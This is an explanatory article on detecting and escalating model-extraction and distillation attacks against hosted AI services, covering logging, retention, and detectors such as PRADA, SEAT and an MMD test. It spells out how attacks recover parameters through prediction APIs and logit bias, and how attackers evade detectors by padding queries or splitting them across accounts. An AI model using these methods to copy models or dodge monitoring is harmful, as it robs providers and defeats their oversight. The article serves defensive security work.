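# Real-time security alerting for AI systems: detecting model extraction and other attacks and escalating them in time

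## What model extraction is and why detection has a deadline

Real-time security alerting for AI systems means monitoring a running AI service for signs of attack and alerting someone who can intervene while it still helps. Many companies sell access to an AI model without handing over the model itself. They keep its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers, on machines they control. Customers send requests to an *inference endpoint*, the network address where the hosted model receives requests and returns answers. Their programs do this through an API, a published set of rules for what a request may contain and what comes back.

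*Model extraction* means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it, without access to its files. Keeping the weights secret only partly protects a model, because every answer carries some information about the model that produced it. Some attacks use algebra to recover the parameters exactly, while others train a new model to imitate the original's answers.

### Recovering parameters by algebra

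The cleanest example is logistic regression, a simple and very common classifier. It takes d numbers describing an item (for an e-mail, perhaps its length and its count of links) and returns the probability that the item belongs to some class, such as spam:

f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here w is a list of d weights, β is a single constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An outsider who wants the model lacks d + 1 numbers. But σ runs backwards as easily as forwards, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out what follows when a service returns the probability along with the label. Each answer becomes a linear equation in the unknowns:

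w·x + β = ln( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) )

With d + 1 unknowns, the attacker needs d + 1 queries, and that many is enough as long as no equation follows from the others. Suppose d = 2 and an attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back 0.27, 0.50 and 0.12. The logarithm turns these into −1, 0 and −2, after rounding. The first equation gives β = −1, the second then gives a first weight of 1, and the third gives a second weight of −1, so the attacker has all of the model's parameters after three queries.

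In experiments on a set of public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also copied models they had trained themselves on Amazon's commercial service. One took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. A small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with it more than 99.9% of the time. Withholding the probabilities and returning only labels raised the number of queries by a factor of up to 100 but did not stop the attacks.

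These equation-solving queries do not depend on one another's answers, so the attacker can choose them all in advance and send them as one batch. An alert that fires after the service has answered that batch is too late to prevent the extraction.

Large language models are much harder to copy this way. They are far bigger, they accept text instead of arbitrary numbers, and their many layers do not reduce to equations that anyone knows how to solve. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer.

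A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The final layer produces these logits by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W, which has one row per token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192. Because every list of logits comes from only h numbers, at most h lists can be linearly independent. An attacker who collects more than h lists can therefore find h, the model's internal width, by counting the independent ones. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives this count despite rounding error. It also yields W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

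No production service returned complete lists of logits, but several returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a *logit bias*, a chosen amount, to the score of any token. Together, these features let an attacker reconstruct the complete list. The attacker uses the bias to push four tokens into the top five beside a fixed reference token, measures the difference between each token's log-probability and the reference's, corrects for the known bias, and repeats the process with the next four. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attack needs more than h prompts.

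With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire final layer of its ada model for about $4, using fewer than 20 million queries. Extracting babbage's final layer cost about $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the full layer would have cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

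In a web post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team wrote that it notified the vulnerable services in December 2023, and that after 90 days Google and then OpenAI limited requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack is still possible but more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features cuts its cost about tenfold. Anthropic was never exposed because it had never offered logit bias. The team doubted that the method could extract a second layer, since a single non-linear step defeats it. Later work of this kind has also extracted fragments. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out from one API call which number format a production model uses for its logits.

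### Training a copy on the answers

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is lawful in itself and routine. AI labs distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic noted in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation without permission is the usual method of model extraction, and it is the attack that worries AI companies in 2026. OpenAI calls it adversarial distillation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

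To extract a model, an attacker writes or generates a large set of prompts covering the abilities it wants, sends them to the endpoint, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers to similar prompts. A service that returns only text doesn't expose logits, and *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences, treats this as the normal condition for distilling through an API. The attacker never learns the original model's parameters, and its own model may have a quite different architecture. Neither matters to the attacker as long as the new model performs well on the tasks it cares about.

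Models that work through a problem before replying produce a *reasoning trace*, a written record of the intermediate steps, which providers often hide or summarise. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries. A campaign that obtains exact traces therefore does more damage per answer than one that obtains only summaries.

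The student may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, biological weapons. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) offers some independent support, describing a collapse of safety behaviour in students trained only on harmless exchanges.

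A single distillation prompt is hard to detect because it looks like a customer's prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a request that the model act as an expert data analyst and lay out its complete reasoning. Many honest users send similar requests, but when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability, the pattern suggests distillation. The evidence therefore builds up over many requests, while the attacker collects more of the model's outputs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) takes the optimistic view that a monitor has a chance to notice the attack before the copy is finished, because copying a model requires so many queries.

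### Why time matters

The service can close an attacker's account to stop sending answers, but it can't recall the answers the attacker has already saved, which may number a million.

Winn Schwartau, a security author, argued in Times Higher Education in 2000 that a network is secure only if its protection lasts longer than the defenders need to detect an attack and react to it. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) defines the three quantities. Protection time, P, is how long the attacker needs to complete the attack. Detection time, D, is how long the defender takes to discover it, and reaction time, R, is how long the defender then takes to restore a safe state. The defender wants P > D + R.

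Ordinary data breaches tend to fail that test badly. In a public database of incidents up to 2016, Farhang and Grossklags found 150 malware and hacking cases with an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only four cases, which is very thin evidence, had usable figures for both discovery and the removal of data. In all four, attackers removed the data before the breach was discovered. In one of them, they removed it after two days, and the breach was discovered on day 15.

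Distillation is a little kinder to the defender, because the loss accumulates. If the attacker collects q answers a day, then

loss ≈ q × (D + R)

where D is now the *detection delay*, from the first query to the alert, and R is the response time, from the alert to the moment the answers stop flowing.

The campaign that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba provides a realistic value for q. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's count of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026, or 640,000 a day for 45 days. If an alert fired after 10 days and the company needed two more to investigate and shut the campaign down, the attacker would get 640,000 × 12, or 7.68 million answers. Detecting the campaign in one day would reduce that to 1.92 million. Even an instant alert would still leave the attacker with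 1.28 million answers, collected during the two-day response. With one-day detection and a four-hour response, the total would be about 750,000.

The formula also gives a deadline. If a useful copy needs N answers, the protection time is N/q. At the same rate, an N of 5 million gives the defender just under eight days for detection and response together. In practice defenders don't know N, and fewer answers can still train a worse student model, so the harm grows gradually as the attacker collects answers. The logistic regression attack has a sharp threshold instead. The equations have no unique solution until the attacker has made d + 1 queries, at which point the copy is perfect, and all of those queries fit in a single batch. No alert is fast enough to stop that, so the protection has to come from limiting what the endpoint returns.

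The estimate is rough, partly because attackers change their pace, and the loss is then the sum of each day's harvest. R also runs until the whole campaign stops, which may be long after the first account closes. Anthropic found that when it banned one account, another took its place. A provider can also reduce q directly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. By the formula, a 90% cut reduces the loss as much as stopping the same campaign in a tenth of the time.

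### From a request to a response

Between the first hostile query and the last one lies a chain of steps, and each adds its own delay.

1. Record. The service stores data about its requests, accounts and machines, which engineers call *telemetry*.
2. Score. A *detector* (a rule, a statistical test or a trained classifier) turns telemetry into a number expressing suspicion.
3. Compare. The system checks the score against a *threshold*.
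4. Alert. If the score is above the threshold, a message goes to a person or to another program.
5. Triage. Someone makes a first examination and decides whether the alert is real and how serious it is.
6. Act. The company blocks or slows the traffic, or an analyst *escalates*, passing the finding to someone with the authority to do so, inside the company or outside it.

The first four steps make up the detection delay, and the last two make up the response time. The detection delay depends heavily on which requests the detector scores together. Liu, Guo and Dong score *traffic windows*, batches of consecutive requests, and mostly use windows of 1,500. At 640,000 requests a day, the campaign in the example would fill such a window in under four minutes. But Anthropic counted more than 25,000 accounts behind it, so an average account sent about 26 requests a day and would have needed eight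 weeks to fill a window alone, while the whole campaign lasted less than seven.

Security teams run the same chain against other attacks. Some attackers probe a model for inputs that fool it, such as a spam message that a filter passes as harmless. A stolen copy of the filter makes that search easier. Others steal a customer's access key, the secret string that identifies a paying account, and run up usage on that account. Still others try to steal the weight files themselves, which would make extraction unnecessary.

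### How to tell whether a detector is any good

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 traffic windows, of which 100 contain an attack. These counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking windows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless windows | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All windows | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The *detection rate*, which research papers call the true positive rate, is the share of attacking items that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Slightly more than half of the alerts are therefore false, even though the first two figures sound excellent. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, which the detector's maker can't control.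 With 10 attacking windows in the 10,000 instead of 100, the same detector's precision drops to about 8%.

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong tested had a false positive rate of 0.3%. It caught every window that contained only attack queries, but only 59% of windows in which one query in twenty was an attack. A detector that misses one window can still catch the campaign in a later one. If each window had an independent 59% chance of detection, the first alert would come after 1.7 windows on average. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the 59% averages over attacks that were easy to spot and attacks whose queries closely resembled normal traffic, and an attack that blends in once will probably blend in again.

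## What an AI service records about its traffic

A detector can score only what the service has recorded. A company that charges for its models must keep some records to bill its customers. The text of prompts and answers is the best evidence of distillation, but services often delete it after 30 days and never store it for some customers.

### One request, field by field

When a customer's program sends a prompt to a hosted model, the request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the access key and looks up the account behind it. The service now has the key, the account holder's name and payment details, and the IP address, which identifies the sender's internet connection. These details reveal little about a single prompt, but analysts later use them to work out which accounts are linked.

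The model then reads the prompt and writes an answer, and the service counts the tokens in both because it charges by the token. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists what a Bedrock log entry can contain. An entry holds the time, account, region, model, type of operation, request identifier, the user or program that made the call, the token counts, and the full text of the request and the response. Bedrock fills in every field except an optional set of labels from the caller, such as a team name. No field holds the IP address, so a detector that needs both the address and the text must match this log against another one.

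Matching logs from different services by time is difficult because their timestamps can mark different moments. Bedrock's timestamp marks when the call is made, while Google Cloud describes its logging time as roughly when the response is returned. If a model takes five minutes to answer, the two methods give times about five minutes apart.

Token counts are useful even without the text of prompts and responses. AWS supplies a query that ranks callers by total input tokens and shows their output tokens and number of calls. An account that sends short prompts day and night and receives very long answers would stand out in the results, but so would a busy, honest customer.

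The service can also compute new data from the text. A classifier can rate how likely a prompt or answer is to break a rule, and OpenAI may keep such ratings in its abuse-monitoring logs beside the text. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

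cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, with two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Two prompts that ask for the same data analysis in different words should score close to 1, so a detector can find variations on a template even when they share few words.

A cruder method compares *shingles*, short overlapping runs of words. "The cat sat down" contains the three-word shingles "the cat sat" and "cat sat down". Google Cloud creates anonymised shingles from the traffic of one of its models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), to look for patterns of misuse. Comparing shingles works well for finding copied passages, but an attacker can defeat it by rewording.

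### Streams, batches and late records

A *batch job* runs on a schedule and processes whatever has accumulated since the last run. *Stream processing* handles each record as it arrives and keeps running totals. Bedrock customers can choose either. AWS can deliver compressed files, each containing many records, to its S3 storage service, or send single events to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, which can pass them on in real time. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* describes a similar choice on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Metrics, simple measurements such as request counts, support alerts in near real time, while log alerts come from queries run at a set frequency.

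Records don't always arrive in order. A server might lose its connection at 12:03 and deliver that minute's records at 12:14. A detector that closed its 12:00–12:05 window on time would have scored it without them. Stream processors handle this with a *watermark*, a running estimate of the time up to which all records have probably arrived, and they close a window only when the watermark has passed its end. If records arrive even later, engineers must choose whether to drop them or reopen the window and correct the score. Waiting longer loses fewer records but delays every alert. Servers also sometimes send a record twice, and the request identifier lets the system discard the copy.

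The delay at each stage varies by company. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much each stage adds to the delay for a request that arrives just as a window opens.

| Stage | Stream, five-minute windows | Nightly batch job |
|---|---|---|
| Model finishes its answer | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Record reaches the log store | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Window fills | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
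| System waits for late records | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Detector computes a score | 1 second | 30 minutes |
| Total | 6.6 minutes | 25.6 hours |

At 640,000 answers a day, the rate of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, an attacker would collect about 2,900 answers before the stream produced its first score and about 680,000 before the batch job did. A company still has good reason to run both. The campaign ran for 45 days, so the attacker would have collected only about 2% of the total during a day's delay, and a nightly job can compare a whole day's traffic with payment records and older accounts, which is expensive to do continuously.

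### What sampling loses

Storing every prompt costs money, so some services keep only a random fraction. Google Cloud lets customers set the fraction of requests recorded in their own logs, from 0 to 1.

Sampling preserves totals quite well. At a rate of 1%, the Alibaba campaign would still have left about 6,400 records a day. What it loses is the connection between requests. Suppose a user sends four requests and the service keeps each with a probability of 1%. The chance of keeping two or more is

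1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06%. The second term is the chance of keeping none, and the third is the chance of keeping exactly one. A detector that needs to compare two requests from the same user will therefore almost never get the chance. An average account in the Alibaba campaign sent about 26 requests a day, which raises the daily chance to 2.8%. Across 25,000 accounts that still leaves some 700 with at least two records, so the campaign would not vanish. But a detector that looks for near-identical prompts needs both members of a pair, and only one pair in 10,000 survives.

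A service can avoid much of this by sampling accounts instead of requests. If it kept everything from a random 1% of accounts, it would have complete histories for about 250 of those 25,000. But an attacker who uses a single account has a 99% chance of escaping the sample. A reasonable compromise is to keep full counts for every account and sample only the text, since counts take up little space.

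Some services keep text only when a classifier has flagged it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes this arrangement for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, with flagged traffic kept for up to 30 days. It suits attacks in which a single prompt looks dangerous, but not distillation, whose prompts give the classifier little reason to flag them.

### How long the text lasts

AI services commonly keep traffic logs for 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API traffic for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or others from harm. Under its standard terms, Google Cloud may log prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

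Some campaigns last longer than 30 days. If a service kept text for exactly 30 days and an analyst first looked on the last day of the Alibaba campaign, the service would already have deleted the text from the first 15 days. That is a third of the total, or 9.6 million exchanges.

Many business customers want no retention. Under a *zero-data-retention* contract, the provider does not store the text of prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this only to customers it has approved. It separately defines "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics and billing information but no customer content. A provider can therefore presumably still count a zero-retention customer's requests and tokens, even though it can't go back and read the prompts. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.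 It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from a customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class and which include Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offers them. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this requirement overrides earlier zero-retention promises. Anthropic can keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as a violation, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

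The rule has since become less strict for some large customers. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme will let them keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and choose fully automated review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new controls reach them. AWS says this exemption ends on December 31, 2026 for Bedrock.

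Privacy law also limits the record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to collect more personal data than their purpose requires or to keep it longer than necessary. Account names and many IP addresses count as personal data, and prompts often contain details about people who have never used the service. But the regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest that can justify processing such data. It sets no fixed retention period, so a provider has to defend the one it chooses.

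### Who holds the logs when another company sells the model

Developers also sell their models through cloud platforms, and the platform may then hold the only copy of the traffic. Arrangements for holding traffic differ even between models on the same platform.

| Model and platform | Text the service keeps | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | All, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody |
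| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All, up to 30 days | Google, and perhaps Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Azure | A sample, after signs of abuse | Microsoft |

Bedrock's policy has changed within six months. When Fable 5 launched in June, customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* now describes that setting as a legacy option that still gives access to Fable 5 but no longer sends anything to Anthropic. Under both this setting and its replacement, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them to meet Anthropic's requirement for human review.

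Google's and Anthropic's documents contradict each other about where Fable 5 data goes on Google Cloud. Google tells customers that they must share the data with Anthropic, and its logging guide describes sending it in real time. Anthropic wrote that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google blocks the sharing by default for projects behind a particular security perimeter, and those customers must file a support request to allow it.

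On Azure, who can access prompts and completions depends on who runs the model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and promises that prompts and completions are not available to OpenAI. For Claude on Azure, Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that operates the model and processes the data.

When the platform doesn't share the text with the developer, the developer can't compare prompts sent through that platform with those it receives directly. An attacker who splits a campaign between OpenAI's own API and Azure leaves part of the text with each company. Each part may look unremarkable, and OpenAI has to rely on Microsoft to notice the Azure part.

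Resellers add another layer between the platform and the people using the model. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* treats a reseller as the customer and its resale of the model as the use. If the reseller sends all its clients' requests through one account, the platform records the reseller's account, payment details and perhaps its IP address, but not who wrote the prompts. The reseller could attach a label for each client, as the optional field on Bedrock allows, but the platform would have to trust those labels. Traffic from a hundred small customers behind one account can look like a single large extraction effort, and a real extraction effort among them can go unnoticed.

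### The customer's own logs are off by default

The abuse-monitoring logs belong to the provider. Customers usually have to switch on logging of their own prompts, which all three large platforms leave off by default.

AWS Bedrock does not log invocations until the customer configures logging, and the log then covers only one of Bedrock's endpoints, omitting calls through the newer bedrock-mantle endpoint. Google's Vertex AI, now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, also leaves logging off until the customer sets it up, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*. Google Cloud does not support logging for Claude models on global endpoints, and it does not log a request and response that together exceed 10 megabytes, which could matter for very long documents.

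Azure collects metrics automatically, but it stores no resource logs until the customer creates a setting for them. Those logs don't include prompts or answers, according to Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*. To record the text, the customer has to route its traffic through a separate gateway product. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for LLM APIs* explains how to set this up. If a customer has set up neither the logs nor the gateway and its access key is stolen, it may see the bill rise but be unable to find out what the thief asked.

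### Keeping more or keeping less

Anthropic bases its case for retaining data on attacks that become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. The argument applies at least as strongly to distillation. Anthropic also expects customers to dislike the policy and says it poses "real risks to our business success", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A company is unlikely to take that risk for data it doesn't think it needs. Microsoft lets eligible Azure customers apply to have human review switched off, but warns that this may make abuse detection less accurate.

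One reason to keep less data is that prompts can contain source code, medical notes, legal advice and unreleased plans. Logs that don't exist can't be stolen or demanded by a court. Retention can also put off customers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who wrote that a big Dutch bank won't use Claude through Azure because of how it handles data. That is one anonymous comment, but Microsoft also objected to the Fable 5 policy. Converting text to embeddings before deleting it gives only limited protection, because researchers have reconstructed short texts almost word for word from their embeddings.

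OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing zero-retention safety systems judge each interaction on its own. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. According to Axios, OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. The system may work well for misuse that OpenAI can describe in advance, but an analyst who discovers a new kind of extraction would find it harder to search last month's prompts for it than with ordinary logs.

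Zero-retention contracts may hinder the detection of model extraction less than the argument about them suggests, because providers grant them to approved customers. An operator who opens thousands of accounts under false names will mostly get the default terms, including the 30-day log. An approved reseller whose clients include the attacker is more worrying, because the provider then has neither the text nor the clients' names.

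## Testing a stream of queries for extraction

A provider that has the text of its prompts can test many of them together. Testing them one at a time rarely works, because each prompt in an extraction campaign could have come from an honest customer. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of honest prompts and 15% of an attacker's prompts ask the model to show its reasoning step by step. Finding this request in one prompt is almost no evidence of an attack. But in a window of 1,500 honest prompts, about 150 will contain the request, and chance will seldom move that count by more than 25. In a window of 1,500 attack prompts, about 225 will contain it.

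The same arithmetic shows how an attacker can hide among honest customers. If the attacker supplies only 75 of the 1,500 prompts, the expected count rises from 150 to just under 154, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector of this kind for image classifiers. It tests each client's queries separately, based on the distances between them. Distances between random pairs of points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the team expected the distances between an honest client's images to do the same.

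The test was designed mainly for attacks that start with a few real pictures. The attacker trains a rough copy of the model on its answers, then makes synthetic pictures by altering the real ones slightly in directions that change the copy's output. If each alteration moves every pixel up or down by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a synthetic picture of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total) is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 away from its original, whatever the original shows. Thousands of such queries produce a spike at 2.8 in the distribution of distances, whereas honest traffic would produce a smooth hump.

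PRADA processes each new query in five steps.

1. The protected model classifies the picture, and the detector retrieves the stored pictures from the same client and class.
2. The detector measures the distance from the new picture to the nearest stored one and adds it to a list, D.
3. It stores the new picture only if that distance exceeds a running cutoff, which keeps near-copies from filling the memory.
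4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, it drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, for the others.
5. It raises an alert if W is below a threshold, δ.

The statistic measures how closely a sample resembles a normal distribution:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample of the same size. W is close to 1 for normally distributed data and lower for other data, so a higher δ produces more alerts.

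Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two small models, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. The table gives the number of queries each attack made before the alert.

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, then a search along lines between them | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Synthetic variants, earlier method | 120 | 430 | 430 |
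| Synthetic variants, large steps | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Colour changes | Not tested | 550 | 440 |

The first two settings gave no false positives. At δ = 0.94 the detector also caught the large-step attack on the signs model, but it raised many false alerts on queries from a self-driving car. The car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, so its queries form tight clusters with wide gaps between them, and the distances between queries are not bell-shaped either.

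PRADA raised its alert after 130 queries, but the large-step attacker had spent the first 100 on real pictures, which PRADA can't distinguish from a customer's. Those 100 queries were the most valuable. A copy trained on them alone agreed with the digits model on 82.9% of test pictures, and about 100,000 more queries would have raised that to 97.9%. The alert did more to protect the model from a follow-up attack, in which the attacker uses the copy to design pictures that trick the original into a chosen wrong answer. Those pictures succeeded 6.5% of the time at that early stage and 39.3% after the full attack.

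An attacker who knows the method can pad the stream with dummy queries that fill out the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten dummy queries for every attack query. They called that a lower bound because they chose suitable distances without making pictures to match, and their attempts to make such pictures from random noise failed. Splitting the queries among several clients is easier, and the team conceded that enough clients would defeat the detector.

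An attacker can also avoid synthetic variants. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, simulated an attacker who sends a large collection of unrelated pictures, such as photographs of clothing submitted to a digit classifier. PRADA was insensitive to this attack because it relies on the pattern of distances that appears when attackers craft new queries from old ones, and collected pictures do not produce that pattern.

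### SEAT and the count of similar pairs

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts near-duplicate queries. It uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each picture into an embedding, trained to give a picture and a slightly altered copy almost the same embedding. The detector counts the pairs of queries in an account whose similarity exceeds a cutoff and flags the account if there are too many. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), extraction queries often differ from harmless ones in how they resemble one another. An operator can build the encoder from an existing model. *FDINet* (2023), which presents a rival detector, reproduced SEAT by using the protected model as the encoder and training it a little further.

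Counting pairs makes a large account much easier to catch than a small one, because n queries form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. An attacker who sends 1,000 near-identical queries from one account creates 499,500 similar pairs. If the attacker splits them evenly across ten accounts, each account contains only 4,950 pairs, about a hundredth as many. The defence therefore works by making the attacker open more accounts. In SEAT's original results, cited by Liu, Guo and Dong, it flagged fewer than 0.05% of harmless accounts across 13 sets of images, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. That increase may not deter an operator who can open 25,000 accounts.

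The idea of looking for near-duplicates came from work on a different attack. An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker without access to the model's files often finds one by sending thousands of versions of one picture and keeping the changes that help. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2019 that a service should encode each query and measure its distance from earlier ones. MindSpore, a machine-learning framework from Huawei, includes a version that rejects queries "remarkably similar" to previous ones. Blacklight, published in 2022, replaced the distances with hashed fingerprints of parts of each picture, much as shingles work for text. A service could then quickly compare each query with those from all accounts, so an attacker could no longer avoid comparison with their earlier queries by opening a new account.

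Both detectors worked well against the attacks that existed at the time. Researchers later redesigned the searches so that successive pictures looked less alike to the detector, and many of these searches evaded detection. Such detectors still make careless searches harder, but they offer little protection against distillation, because someone training a student model wants prompts that differ from one another.

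### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Liu, Guo and Dong's June 2026 detector compares a window of prompts with a batch of harmless ones. An encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and a statistical test called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far apart the two sets of embeddings are. MMD is a standard test of whether two samples came from the same distribution.

It needs a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a sample X of m points and a sample Y of n points, the formula is

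MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This is the average similarity within X, plus the average similarity within Y, minus twice the average similarity between X and Y. If both samples come from the same distribution, points are about as similar across the samples as within them, so the terms roughly cancel.

A small case with single numbers instead of embeddings shows how it works. Take the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2) and compare X = {0, 1} with Y = {2, 3}. Each sample has one pair of points, 1 apart, so each of the first two terms is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The four pairs between the samples are 2, 3, 1 and 2 apart, with similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The result is

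0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.77

If Y is instead {0.5, 1.5}, which overlaps X, the terms within each sample stay the same, but the similarities between X and Y rise to 0.882, 0.325, 0.882 and 0.882, averaging 0.743. The result is 1.213 − 1.486, or about −0.27. It can be negative because the formula only estimates the squared quantity, whose true value is never below zero. When the two distributions are identical, the estimates scatter around zero on both sides.

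Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. The similarities between them depend on the kernel's width, which determines how quickly the kernel's value falls with distance. Liu, Guo and Dong set the width from the median distance between harmless embeddings, then average the kernels for half, one, two and four times that width.

The provider still has to decide how large a score is suspicious, and it does this with harmless traffic alone.

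1. It sets aside a reference pool of past prompts that it believes to be harmless.
2. It draws two batches from the pool, computes MMD² between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The results show how much harmless batches differ by chance.
3. It sets the threshold, τ, at the 95th percentile of those 1,000 values.
4. When a new window T arrives, it draws L reference batches of the same size, R₁ to R_L, and averages the comparisons. The experiments used L = 20.

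   s(T) = (1/L) Σ MMD²(R_ℓ, T)

5. It flags the window if s(T) > τ.

Nobody has to supply an example of an attack, so the provider can run the test against extraction methods it has never met.

Only 0.3% of harmless windows triggered an alert, well below the 5% that a 95th-percentile threshold implies, because step 4 averages the comparisons. A single harmless comparison exceeds the threshold one time in 20, but an average of 20 comparisons exceeds it much less often. The rate was 5.3% with one reference batch per window, close to the implied 5%, and five batches were enough to lower it to 0.3%.

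### How well the test worked

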